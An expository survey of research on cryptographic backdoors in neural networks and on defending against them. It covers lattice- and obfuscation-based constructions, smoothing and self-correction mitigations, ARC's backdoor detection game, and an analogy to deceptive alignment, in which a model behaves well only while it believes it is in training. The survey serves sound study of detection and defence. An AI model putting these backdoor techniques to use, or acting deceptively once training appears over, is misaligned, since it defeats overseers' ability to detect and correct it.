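Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that gives its owner an advantage and works in networks of many layers. The first layer must be a random matrix A that compresses n inputs into m numbers and stays fixed during training. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The attacker picks a random vector z of +1s and −1s, then draws A so that A·z is almost zero. Adding z to any input then hardly changes the network's output. This gives the attacker two clearly different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, which could produce a false match, for example, but it does not reverse a classification.

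The tampered matrix is statistically close to an honest one, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can do little to tell them apart. If the first layer maps n inputs to m outputs, the tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee is strong only when m is much smaller than n. In the demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues, which uses small images of clothing, m is 256 and n is 784, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and the bound gives almost no guarantee.

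The attacker's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m). Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as those of the attacker's pairs. In small experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs, A·z was about a billion times smaller than three ordinary search methods could achieve. But the statistical guarantee no longer holds when A·z is this small. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect the backdoor, but they have not proved it.

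Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, although nobody planted them and no efficient algorithm can find them. This is more directly relevant to ARC's project than a planted backdoor, whose key is known to the attacker. Nobody knows the key in an honestly trained network, and a complete record of the training would not contain it, because no step of the training computes it.

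Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used obfuscation to extend white-box backdoors to much more general models, including a broad class of neural networks and language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), their method converts a network into a Boolean circuit, embeds a cryptographic backdoor and converts the result back into a network. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides what the circuit contains. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the result requires the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits too. The theorem therefore shows that a backdoored obfuscated network looks like a clean obfuscated network, but not that it looks like a network produced by normal training. The method is also far too slow to use.

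Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to make the constructions practical. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature backdoor to image classifiers and uses it to watermark models and track who uses them, but the backdoor is undetectable only to people who can do no more than query the model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the sparse-direction idea from the ReLU construction to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes a backdoor for modern image classifiers that withstood several post-training defences. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the last two papers rely on different assumptions from theirs and use computational or empirical notions of undetectability.

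Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor into transformers, the type of network behind current language models, by compiling cryptographic functions into the weights. No efficient attacker can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that the construction is not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights. As with the signature backdoor, an inspector may discover that the backdoor exists without being able to trigger it.

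### Averaging over nearby inputs

A client who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose a defence for models whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Instead of using the model's output h(x) directly, the client adds random Gaussian noise of size σ to x many times and averages the outputs. Two inputs that are close together share almost the same cloud of noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much. If h̃ is the averaged model, then for any two inputs x and y

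|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. This holds for every h, however malicious its designer. The client can estimate the average by sampling. About 100,000 noisy runs give it to within 0.01 with a probability of nearly 99 per cent, regardless of how many inputs the model has.

Averaging also blurs the model, so the defence relies on the true function being smooth to preserve accuracy. The attacker does not control this function, which is what the model was supposed to learn. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are spread uniformly over some region, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error, where d is the number of coordinates in each input. For example, if the model's average error is ε and L is at most d^(−3/4), choosing σ = ε·d^(1/4) keeps the error below 3ε, and an attacker then has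 to flip on the order of √d input bits to change the output substantially.

If the true function is less smooth than the client assumed, the averaged model may be inaccurate, but the client can discover this by testing it on ordinary data. A more serious problem is that an attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor with a larger trigger. For example, error-correcting codes let the signature backdoor recognise a signature even after the noise has damaged part of it. The client could raise σ, but enough noise makes the model useless on clean inputs as well.

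*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to defeat averaging. Suppose a tax authority uses a model to flag suspicious returns, and an attacker wants one particular return to pass. The attacker can corrupt the model on that return and everything near it. This region is too small a part of all possible returns to change the model's measured accuracy, but it contains almost every noisy copy of the target return. The averaged model is therefore smooth there but still gives the wrong answer.

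### Correcting a model without finding the backdoor

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model at random points from the whole range of inputs instead of points near the target. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without needing to detect them, and credit the comparison to Or Zamir. The technique comes from work in the 1980s and 1990s on programs that correct their own errors. It applies when one can compute a function's value at any chosen input from its values at random inputs.

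Linear functions have this property. Take whole numbers from 0 to 99, with arithmetic that wraps around at 100, and let the true function multiply its input by 7. A model f computes it correctly except at x = 13, where the attacker has changed the answer from 91 to 0, so 1 per cent of the outputs are corrupt. To evaluate the model at 13, the client does not use f(13). They pick a random number r and compute

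f(x + r) − f(r).

If r is 58, this is f(71) − f(58) = 97 − 6 = 91, which is correct. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) attributes this form of correction to Lipton.

The method works because r and x + r are each uniformly random, whatever x the attacker chose. Each has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a corrupt output, so the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. In this example it is wrong for exactly two values of r, 0 and 13. Repeating the calculation with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to at most about 0.12 per cent with three votes, and to below one in 30 million with eleven. The client does not learn whether there was a backdoor or where it was.

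Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success in general as producing accurate outputs that are essentially those of some clean model that does not depend on which accurate model the attacker supplied. They call a procedure that returns a whole clean model a global mitigator. A local mitigator returns only the clean answer for one given input, which can take far fewer resources. Both need a suspect model that is accurate on average, which the client can check with a modest number of labelled examples. Both must also use far fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the client could discard the suspect model and train a new one.

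### Which functions this reaches

The simple formula fails for linear functions of real numbers on a bounded region, because x + r may fall outside the region and its distribution depends on the x the attacker picked. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues choose two random points on a line with x, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. They fit a line to the model's outputs at these two points to estimate the value at x, repeat this several times and take the median of the estimates.

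The number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables n, and the method needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. However, the method magnifies errors. In a region with many dimensions, both random points usually lie far from x and at almost the same distance from it, so a small error in either output tilts the line a lot. The error at x can be about n times the model's typical error. For n = 1,000, the theorem requires the suspect model's error on most inputs to be no more than 1/20,000 of the error the client will tolerate in the final answer. A refined method reduces this magnification somewhat and stops the attacker from biasing the average answer, if the noise in the true data is harmless.

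The same method works for polynomials of degree k, using k + 1 points on the line instead of two. The magnification grows to roughly (nk²)^k, which is 160,000 for 100 variables and degree 2, before constant factors. The method is therefore practical only for low degrees or extremely accurate models.

The global mitigator handles certain functions of n inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. For example, the majority of three inputs is

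½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The method requires every weight in the true function to be either zero or at least some size τ, here one half, and the suspect model to be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of the inputs, or about 0.17 per cent. Each of the suspect model's weights is then off by at most one sixth, so the four nonzero weights remain at least one third in size and the others are at most one sixth. The standard Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the suspect model and lists the products with large weights. Every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list, so the attacker cannot influence it. The client then re-estimates the weights from honest labelled data.

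This covers functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, as well as shallow decision trees. For trees of depth log n, having the suspect model helps. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, while the standard method for learning such trees from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or some 10³⁰ for n = 1,000.

These methods do not work for functions without structure. If the true function assigns a random bit to each input, knowing its value at one input doesn't help predict its value at any other. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a mitigator is then essentially no better than relearning the function from examples. They also use a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman to show that no general method can beat relearning for every distribution of inputs. All their positive results assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed and that the client knows in advance that the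 true function is close to one of the suitable kinds. Photographs and text are not uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that the functions people want image classifiers or language models to compute are close to linear, low-degree or heavy in this sense. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models.

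Their mitigators use only the model's outputs, not its weights, so they remove a backdoor without explaining anything about the network. They also require that the true function be set by nature rather than by the attacker, though the attacker may choose the input. Christiano and colleagues reverse these roles in their runtime detection game, where the attacker chooses the function and the trigger is picked at random.

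## The backdoor detection game with unlimited computation

The game has an attacker, a defender and a neutral referee who makes the random choices. It also has a class F of functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. F might contain, for example, every function that networks of a certain architecture can compute. A small number ε limits how much the attacker may change. Christiano and colleagues define a round as follows:

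1. The attacker picks a distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from F.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but the two may differ on a random input from D with probability at most ε.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input from D. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*.
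5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting on heads or rejecting on tails.

The defender gets a full description of one function and can evaluate it on as many random inputs from D as they like, but never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. If the attacker cannot find an f* that obeys the rules, the defender automatically wins when the coin lands tails. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so only confidence above one half is interesting.

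The attacker may choose any f* in F. Most research on backdoors instead assumes that the attacker can only corrupt training data, which is a considerable limit. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if a training procedure learns a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and recover the rule. The defender can't do this when the attacker writes f* directly, because there is no such procedure to rerun.

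In this version of the game, the defender has unlimited time and can tabulate the function on every input. The game is still not trivial, because the table does not show what the function returned before the attacker changed it. Nobody could run such a defence on a large network, but Jacob Hilton argued in a 2024 talk for the Alignment Research Center that it is worth studying because faster techniques can sometimes approximate a slow algorithm.

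### Why the attacker must choose f first

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would generally be unable to detect the backdoor. The attacker would find two functions in F that agree on almost every input and use an input where they disagree as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender could not tell which one was altered.

Drawing the trigger at random is not enough to prevent this if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show why using password checkers, functions that return 1 on exactly one input. Let D be uniform over all 2ⁿ inputs. An attacker who knows the trigger x* picks as f the checker whose password is x*, and as f* a checker with some other random password. This removes a backdoor that was already in f at x* instead of adding one there. The two functions disagree only on the two passwords, a fraction 2/2ⁿ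 of the inputs. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the defender receives a checker with a random password and an unrelated random input, so no method can do better than guessing.

The rules require the attacker to choose the password of f before the referee draws the trigger x*. The trigger is almost certainly not that password, so f returns 0 on it and f* must return 1. The defender can therefore reject whenever the checker accepts the input, and this rule fails with probability 1/2ⁿ.

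### How much the defender can achieve

The answer for a general class depends on its VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling the inputs in the set with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The password checkers have VC dimension 1, because for any one input some checker accepts it and another rejects it, but no checker accepts two inputs. Functions that return 1 on an interval of the number line and 0 elsewhere have VC dimension 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right.

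Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof gives explicit limits on that factor. The defender has a method that fails with probability at most 15dε, and the attacker can make any method fail with probability at least ½(d − 1)ε, or one half if that is smaller. For d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the best possible failure probability is therefore between about 0.00005 and 0.0015. As d grows, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and can do no better than guess once ε reaches 1/(d − 1).

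### The defence: learn, vote and compare

The defender wants to know what the original function f would return on the input they received. If their function returns something else, the input is probably the trigger. They don't have f, but their function agrees with f on nearly all inputs, so they can try to learn f by evaluating their function on random inputs.

A sample may include an input on which f* and f differ, and a learner trained on even one altered label might predict the altered value at x*. Small samples make this unlikely. In the example with ε = 10⁻⁶, the defence uses samples of 200,000 inputs, so each sample has at most a one in five chance of containing an altered label. A sample of two million would contain two altered labels on average if the attacker used the whole allowance. But samples that are too small do not give the learner enough information about f.

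The learner is the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 and Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) describe in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*. It lists every way that functions in F can label the m inputs made up of the sample and the new input. It then draws an arrow between any two labellings that differ on a single input, choosing the directions so that no labelling has more than d arrows leaving it. Haussler and colleagues proved that this is always possible. If the labels in the sample allow both values for the new input, an arrow joins the two remaining labellings, and the learner predicts the value at its head.

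The prediction is wrong only if the arrow leads away from the true labelling. At most d arrows lead away from it, and each belongs to a different one of the m inputs. Since all m inputs come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of error is at most d/m. With d = 100 and m = 200,001, this bound is about 0.0005.

The defender repeats the procedure many times with fresh samples and rejects if more than half of the predictions differ from the given function's value. If the coin lands heads, the samples contain no altered labels, so the predictions contain only ordinary errors. If 0.05 per cent of predictions are wrong on average, more than half are wrong on at most 0.1 per cent of inputs.

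If the coin lands tails, the majority can be wrong only if at least a quarter of the samples contain an altered label, or if the learner would get at least a quarter of its predictions at x* wrong even with correct labels. Each sample independently contains an altered label with probability at most one fifth, so with r votes the chance that at least a quarter of the samples do is at most e^(−r/200), which is below 0.00005 for 2,000 votes. The learner's average error is 0.05 per cent, so the chance that it gets at least a quarter of its predictions wrong is at most 0.2 per cent.

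Averaging over heads and tails gives a failure probability of about 0.0015. The 2,000 votes use 400 million function values in total. More votes would hardly help, because the learner may get certain inputs wrong with almost any sample.

This calculation relies on the referee drawing the trigger after the attacker has fixed f. The bound d/m holds for an input drawn at random from D independently of f, so it applies to the trigger. The attacker's later choice of f* can corrupt samples, but it cannot change the trigger to an input where f is hard to learn.

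Christiano and colleagues adapted the defence from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). The attacker in that paper replaces a fraction η of the training set to cause an error on one particular test input. Suppose the set has a million examples and the attacker may replace 1,000 of them. The learner splits the set into about 7,000 groups of roughly 143 examples, trains a separate model on each group and takes a majority vote. The attacker can spoil at most 1,000 groups, or about one vote in seven. If some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is proportional to dη, which matches the dependence on dε in the game.

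### The attack on a shattered set

The attacker takes a set of d inputs that F shatters and chooses one of them, s, as a safe point. Under D, each of the other d − 1 inputs has probability ε, and s has the rest. The attacker labels s with 0 and the other inputs by coin tosses, then uses a function in F with these labels as f. If the referee draws any input except s as the trigger, the attacker picks an f* in F that has the opposite label there and the same labels on the rest of the set. Under D, f and f* differ with probability exactly ε, which the rules allow.

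Flipping one entry in a list of random labels produces another list of random labels. Since the class realises every labelling, the labels of the other inputs give no information about the original label at x*. The defender can safely accept when they receive s, but can only guess on any other input.

With d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the 99 other inputs have a total probability of 0.000099, and the defender loses half of the rounds in which one of them comes up. Unlimited computation does not help, because the original label appears nowhere in what the defender receives. The cryptographic backdoors pose a different kind of obstacle, since the information is present but infeasible to extract.

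### Averaging over nearby functions

Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that does not relearn the function from samples. The defender picks a random function h from F that is likely to be close to the given function f′, and rejects if h and f′ disagree on the given input. The probability of picking h is proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the probability that the two functions differ on a random input from D, and P(h) is a weight that the defender assigns to h beforehand. The number m controls how tightly the choice concentrates around f′. For m = 10⁶, a function that differs from f′ on one input in a million keeps 37 per cent of its weight, while one that differs on ten in a million keeps less than 0.005 per cent. Physicists call this kind of distribution a Boltzmann distribution.

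Because f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, replacing one with the other changes the probability of picking any particular h by a factor of at most exp(2mε). So if functions picked around f usually agree with f at a random trigger, functions picked around f* usually do too. They then disagree with f* at the trigger, which exposes the backdoor. A larger m keeps h closer to the given function but makes the choice of h more sensitive to the attacker's change. Christiano and colleagues set m = 1/ε, which makes the maximum factor e², or about 7.4.

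With suitable weights P, this method fails with probability at most a constant times dε · log(1/(dε)). In the running example the logarithm is about 9, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker than that of the voting defence. The paper shows that this style of proof cannot remove the logarithm, because functions slightly different from f always keep some of their weight.

In return, the method needs only one random function instead of thousands of rounds of learning. For a neural network, a defender might approximate the method by adding random noise to the given network's weights instead of training a new network. The defender can also test whether the method suits the function they have. If the functions picked around f′ rarely differ from f′, the same is true around f, up to a small correction, whatever the VC dimension of the class.

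Work on data poisoning suggests that this kind of randomness can be essential. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where no function in the class fits the clean data perfectly. Even an attacker with a small budget can then push any deterministic learner's error close to 1. A learner that picks functions at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as their errors on the data grow, keeps its excess error to about √(dη), and no learner can do much better. For d = 100 and η = 10⁻⁶, that is 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for dη, ignoring constants and logarithms. The game avoids this harder case because f always belongs to F.

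### The analogy with deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term deceptive alignment and illustrated it with a robot on a small grid. Its designers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the first two runs are training. If it goes to B in either of them, the designers will modify it to want A. A robot that goes to B in the first run therefore gets there only once. If it goes to A in both training runs instead, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three. To plan this way, the robot must care about later runs, know what its training rewards, and expect the threat of modification to end.

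The Alignment Research Center matches the parts of this story to the game:

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Distribution D | The inputs the model sees in training |
| Original function f | A model that behaves well everywhere |
| Backdoored function f* | A model that behaves well only while it believes it is in training |
| Trigger x* | An input with clues that training is over |

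In reality no attacker picks D or f. ARC lets the attacker do so because it does not want to assume much about either.

Whether the defence could work then depends on ε, the share of training inputs on which the deceptive model misbehaves. ARC argues that this share should be small compared with 1/d, because otherwise the model would misbehave often during training, and training would remove the behaviour. The argument treats a network's VC dimension as similar to its number of parameters, and assumes that training data grows in proportion to that number. For example, if a network with a billion parameters trains on a billion examples and misbehaves on one in a million, it does so about a thousand times.

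However, this only rules out values of ε well above 1/d, and the bound of 15dε guarantees that the defence does better than a coin toss only when ε is less than 1/(30d). The VC dimension can also be much larger than the number of parameters. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that for networks built from units such as ReLUs, the VC dimension grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers, times a logarithmic factor. For a network with a hundred layers, that could lower the required ε by a factor of a hundred or more.

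ARC acknowledges that VC-dimension bounds are known to be weak for neural networks, but points out that the defence itself relies on learning, so it should improve wherever learning does better than the bounds predict. ε would also be tiny for a model that reliably recognises training, because such a model would misbehave on almost no training inputs.

ARC considers the random trigger a more serious flaw in the analogy. The inputs that a deceptive model treats as evidence that training is over are not random draws from the training distribution, and may hardly occur in it at all. The learner's error bound applies only to random inputs from D, so it guarantees nothing about such a trigger, however small ε is.

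Relearning may also reproduce the deception. The defence assumes that a new model trained on the suspect model's outputs will resemble f, but ordinary training produced the deceptive model. If the new models are also deceptive, they may defect on the same input, and their vote will then match the suspect model's output and raise no alarm.

The same concern applies to other methods that replace a strange function with a more normal one. ARC notes that many of them may favour deception, because a deceptive model could be the more normal one. For example, planning towards a goal is a more general strategy than following a collection of specific rules. Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in averaging over nearby functions, partly because it might reveal odd behaviour in f itself. ARC also suggests changing the game to give the attacker more control over the trigger.

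## What a defender with limited computation can and cannot do

The voting defence takes too much computation to run as it stands. For a class with VC dimension 100 and a sample of 200,000 inputs, its learner may have to list about 10³⁷² labellings. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study the game with a defender who must finish in polynomial time. This defender still wins for classes that are easy to learn and for some that are hard to learn, but loses once the class is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

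### Efficient defendability

Let n be the number of input bits and δ the failure probability the defender will accept. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ above zero and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), a defender can win with probability at least 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

The condition on ε restricts the attacker. Without it, practically no class would qualify, because the attack on a shattered set makes every method fail with probability at least ½(d − 1)ε, even with unlimited time. For d = 101 and ε = 0.001 that is 5 per cent, so no defender could guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 per cent. Under the definition, a defender who wants a smaller δ may require a smaller ε, but only polynomially smaller. The running time may not grow with 1/ε, so a defender who faces a change to one input in 2ⁿ cannot spend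 2ⁿ steps looking for it.

Under this definition, an attacker can defeat the defender only if the defender's computation is limited. Christiano and colleagues assume that every function in the class has a description of polynomial length, say R bits. There are at most 2^R such descriptions, so the class cannot shatter more than R inputs, which means its VC dimension is at most R. With unlimited time, the voting defence fails with probability at most 15Rε, which is below any given δ if ε is small enough.

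### Classes that are easy to learn

The standard formal notion of an easy class is PAC learnability, introduced by Leslie Valiant in 1984. A PAC learner receives random inputs from D, each labelled with the value of an unknown function f from the class. It must, with high probability, return a program that disagrees with f on at most a chosen fraction of inputs. It must do this for every f in the class and every D, in time polynomial in n and in the inverses of the permitted error and failure probability. The program it returns need not belong to the class.

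Any efficient PAC learner gives an efficient defence, because the defender can use it in place of the slow learner in the voting scheme. To win 99 per cent of the time, the defender sets the learner a target of erring on at most one input in 1,200, and allows it to miss this target with probability 1/1,200. Each model's prediction at a random input is then wrong with probability at most 1/600. The defender trains 922 models on separate samples and takes their vote. Ordinary prediction errors add at most 0.5 per cent to the failure probability, and altered labels in the samples add slightly less than 0.5 per cent.

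The bound on ε comes from requiring that each sample have at most a one in five chance of containing an altered label. If the learner needs a million examples to reach this accuracy, ε can be at most one in five million. The more examples a class takes to learn, the smaller the attacker's change must be for this defence to work.

### Classes that are hard to learn but easy to defend

Learning is sufficient for defence but not always necessary. Christiano and colleagues prove this in the random oracle model, an idealised setting in which every program can call a public function, the oracle, that returns an independent random bit for each string. Their example is a class of functions with one function for each n-bit key K. On input x, the function calls the oracle on K followed by x and returns the answer.

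If D is uniform, any two of these functions almost certainly differ on about half of the inputs. An attacker who has picked one of them as f therefore cannot find another that agrees with it almost everywhere. Concentrating D on a few inputs doesn't help the attacker, because each of those inputs then has probability above ε and the attacker may not change the output there. An attacker without a valid f* loses automatically when the coin lands tails, so the defender can accept every time.

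An efficient learner does badly on the same class, although a few examples contain all the information it needs. A wrong key agrees with each example with probability one half, so after 2n examples the true key is almost certainly the only one that fits them all. But the oracle's answers for one key give no information about any other key, so the learner has to try keys one at a time, and for n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ of them.

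The same argument works without an oracle if the functions read their values from a fixed random table. But the table has 2²ⁿ entries, so nobody could evaluate the functions efficiently.

In this example the defender wins only because the attacker has no legal move. Christiano and colleagues fix this with a new class, which they call special-cased random functions. Each one consists of a function g from the old class, a special input s and a bit y, and it returns y on s and g(x) on every other input x. The attacker can now always move by keeping g, setting s to the trigger x*, and setting y to the opposite of f(x*). This changes the function on at most two inputs, the trigger and the previous special input.

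The class is as hard to learn as before, but easy to defend. The defender reads s directly from the function's description, without trying to predict the function's outputs, and rejects the input exactly when it equals s. When inputs are uniformly random, a clean function triggers a false alarm only if the input equals its own special input, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Christiano and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture 5.4) that if one-way functions exist, there is also such a class in the ordinary model of computation, made up of functions that anyone can evaluate efficiently. The natural candidate replaces the oracle with a pseudorandom function, which is just as hard to learn, but the defender's side of the argument may then fail because two different keys could give nearly identical functions. For example, we can add a random string z to the key of any pseudorandom function and flip the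 output at z. The result is still pseudorandom, because no efficient observer would notice one flipped output among 2ⁿ, but changing z alters the function on only two inputs. Christiano and colleagues think the proof might not be too hard to adapt, but the conjecture still appears to be open.

### A backdoor that no efficient defender can detect

Special-cased functions are easy to defend because their descriptions reveal the special input. Obfuscation lets an attacker hide that input, which makes defense much harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. This is Theorem 5.5 in the current version of their paper and Theorem 5.2 in the Alignment Research Center's blog post, which uses an older numbering.

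The attacker takes D to be uniform and picks a random key K for a puncturable pseudorandom function F_K with a single output bit. The original function f is an obfuscated circuit for F_K. After the referee draws the trigger x*, the attacker punctures K at x*, writes the opposite of the correct output into the circuit as a constant, and obfuscates the result to get f*. The proof also uses an intermediate circuit f̃, which never appears in the game. Before obfuscation, the three circuits contain the following:

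| Circuit | Key inside | Output on x* | Output on any other x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original f | K | F_K(x*), computed from K | F_K(x) |
| Intermediate f̃ | K punctured at x* | F_K(x*), stored as a constant | F_K(x) |
| Backdoored f* | K punctured at x* | 1 − F_K(x*), stored as a constant | F_K(x) |

All three have the same size, after padding if necessary. The backdoored circuit differs from the original on exactly one input, so the attack works with ε = 2⁻ⁿ. For large enough n, this is smaller than any inverse polynomial, so no choice of p in the definition excludes the attack.

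The proof starts from what the defender sees on heads and gets to what they see on tails by changing one thing at a time:

(f, x) → (f, x*) → (f̃, x*) → (f*, x*).

Replacing x with x* makes no difference, because both are uniformly random and the attacker built f before the referee drew x*. This step requires no cryptographic assumption, only the rule that the attacker must commit to f before seeing the trigger. The same rule gives the defender a chance when computation is unlimited, but here it is part of the proof that the attack works.

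Replacing f with f̃ relies on iO, since the two underlying circuits have the same size and compute the same function.

Replacing f̃ with f* relies on the security of puncturing, and so on one-way functions. The new constant is the opposite of the correct bit, rather than a random string as in the general method of Sahai and Waters, but the punctured key still hides the change. Suppose that a test returned "clean" for 54 per cent of intermediate circuits but only 50 per cent of backdoored ones. Someone with the punctured key and a bit b could write b into the circuit as the constant for x*, obfuscate the circuit and run the test. If b is the true value, the circuit is intermediate and the test returns "clean" 54 per cent of the time. If b is random, the circuit is equally likely to be intermediate or backdoored, so the test returns "clean" 52 per cent of the time. This gap would distinguish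 the true value from a random bit, which contradicts the security of the punctured key.

Each replacement gives an efficient defender at most a negligible advantage, so the defender wins with probability at most negligibly above one half. This holds even if the defender knows exactly how the attacker works, apart from K and the obfuscator's random bits. The rules allow the attacker to know which defence they face, but they don't need to, because the same attack works against every efficient defender.

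A defender with unlimited time would win almost every round. If n is 128 and a million bits are enough to describe each circuit, the voting defence fails with probability at most about 4 × 10⁻³². So the circuit and the input contain enough information to expose the trigger, and the only difficulty is extracting that information.

The theorem also applies to neural networks large enough to imitate these circuits. If an efficient defence worked for all such networks, a defender in the circuit game could win by converting the circuit they received into a network and applying the defence.

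### Whether the result depends on obfuscation

The attack needs obfuscation partly because an ordinary punctured key, such as the one in the tree construction, would reveal x*. Some pseudorandom functions have private puncturing, so the punctured key also hides the punctured input. The Alignment Research Center suggests such a function might be enough for the construction, but does not work this out.

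An attacker could start with a circuit that contains a key punctured at a random input z. To insert the backdoor, they replace that key with the same key punctured at x* instead. The defender then has to decide whether the puncture is at x* or somewhere else, which private puncturing prevents an efficient observer from doing. With a single output bit, however, the circuit's output at the puncture will be correct about half of the time by chance, and the attacker then has no valid backdoor. A defender who always accepted would therefore win about three quarters of the rounds, still far from the confidence close to 1 that efficient defendability requires. Some versions of private puncturing also let the owner of the key choose the output at the puncture, which would remove this problem for the attacker.

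Cryptographers have built both kinds of function from lattice assumptions such as learning with errors. If the sketch is right, the hardness of runtime detection does not depend on whether iO exists. The attack would also take much less computation, because the attacker would not have to run an obfuscator.

The attack does not depend on the attacker's freedom to choose D either, since it uses the uniform distribution. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) finds a similar pattern in defence against adversarial inputs, a related problem where the distribution is fixed from the start. A defence exists for every task with bounded VC dimension, but a cryptographic construction, using different tools from those of Christiano and colleagues, shows that an efficient defence does not always exist.

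### From explaining to defending

The theorem is about detecting triggers, but it also limits what an efficient explainer can do. Suppose an efficient algorithm E could read any circuit C and write an explanation π of it. Suppose also that a second efficient algorithm V could use π to decide, for a given input x, whether C(x) came from the circuit's ordinary rule or from a hard-coded exception. A defender could then play the game as follows:

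1. Run E on the circuit they received to get π.
2. Run V on the circuit, π and the input they received.
3. Reject if V reports an exception, and accept otherwise.

On heads the output comes from the ordinary rule F_K, and on tails it comes from a hard-coded exception, so this defender would win every round. The theorem rules that out, so E and V cannot both exist. Even if they gave the right answer in only 51 per cent of rounds, however large n is, the defender would still win more often than the theorem allows.

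As with static detection, a better language for explanations does not help if E and V together must get from the code to the verdict in polynomial time. How they divide the work does not matter. If E only copied the circuit into π, V would have to reach the verdict from the circuit alone, and V also runs in polynomial time.

Yet the n-bit key K is a short explanation that V could use efficiently to expose the trigger. The algorithm E cannot exist, because it would have to find K, or something equally useful, in the obfuscated code.

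On x*, the intermediate circuit looks up a stored constant, while the original circuit calculates the same answer, and obfuscation hides this difference. So an efficient explainer also cannot reliably report how an obfuscated circuit produced a particular output, even when the output is correct and there is no backdoor.

### Average behaviour

ARC's estimator is meant to predict averages over many inputs, and the argument from explaining to defending does not apply to such averages. The average outputs of f and f* over random inputs differ by exactly 2⁻ⁿ, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for n = 128. An explanation that leaves out the exception still gives the right average to any accuracy that could matter. An estimator may therefore return the same number for both circuits and be accurate about both, but that number would not help a defender tell them apart.

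The same is true of the probability of a catastrophe. If the output on x* were catastrophic and every other output harmless, the probability over random inputs would be 2⁻ⁿ, and an estimate of zero would be close enough. But this probability is an average over D, so it does not describe the risk if somebody could submit x* on purpose, or if the model came to receive inputs from a different distribution in which x* was common.

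This shows only that one proof of hardness fails for averages. An obfuscated circuit may still have an average that is difficult to deduce from its structure.

### Networks that come from training

The theorem is a worst-case result about circuits that an attacker writes directly. Ordinary training on random labelled examples could not produce the circuits in the proof. If an efficient training procedure, given only examples of F_K, returned a network that predicted F_K on new inputs, anyone could use the procedure to distinguish F_K from a random function, whose values at new inputs nobody can predict.

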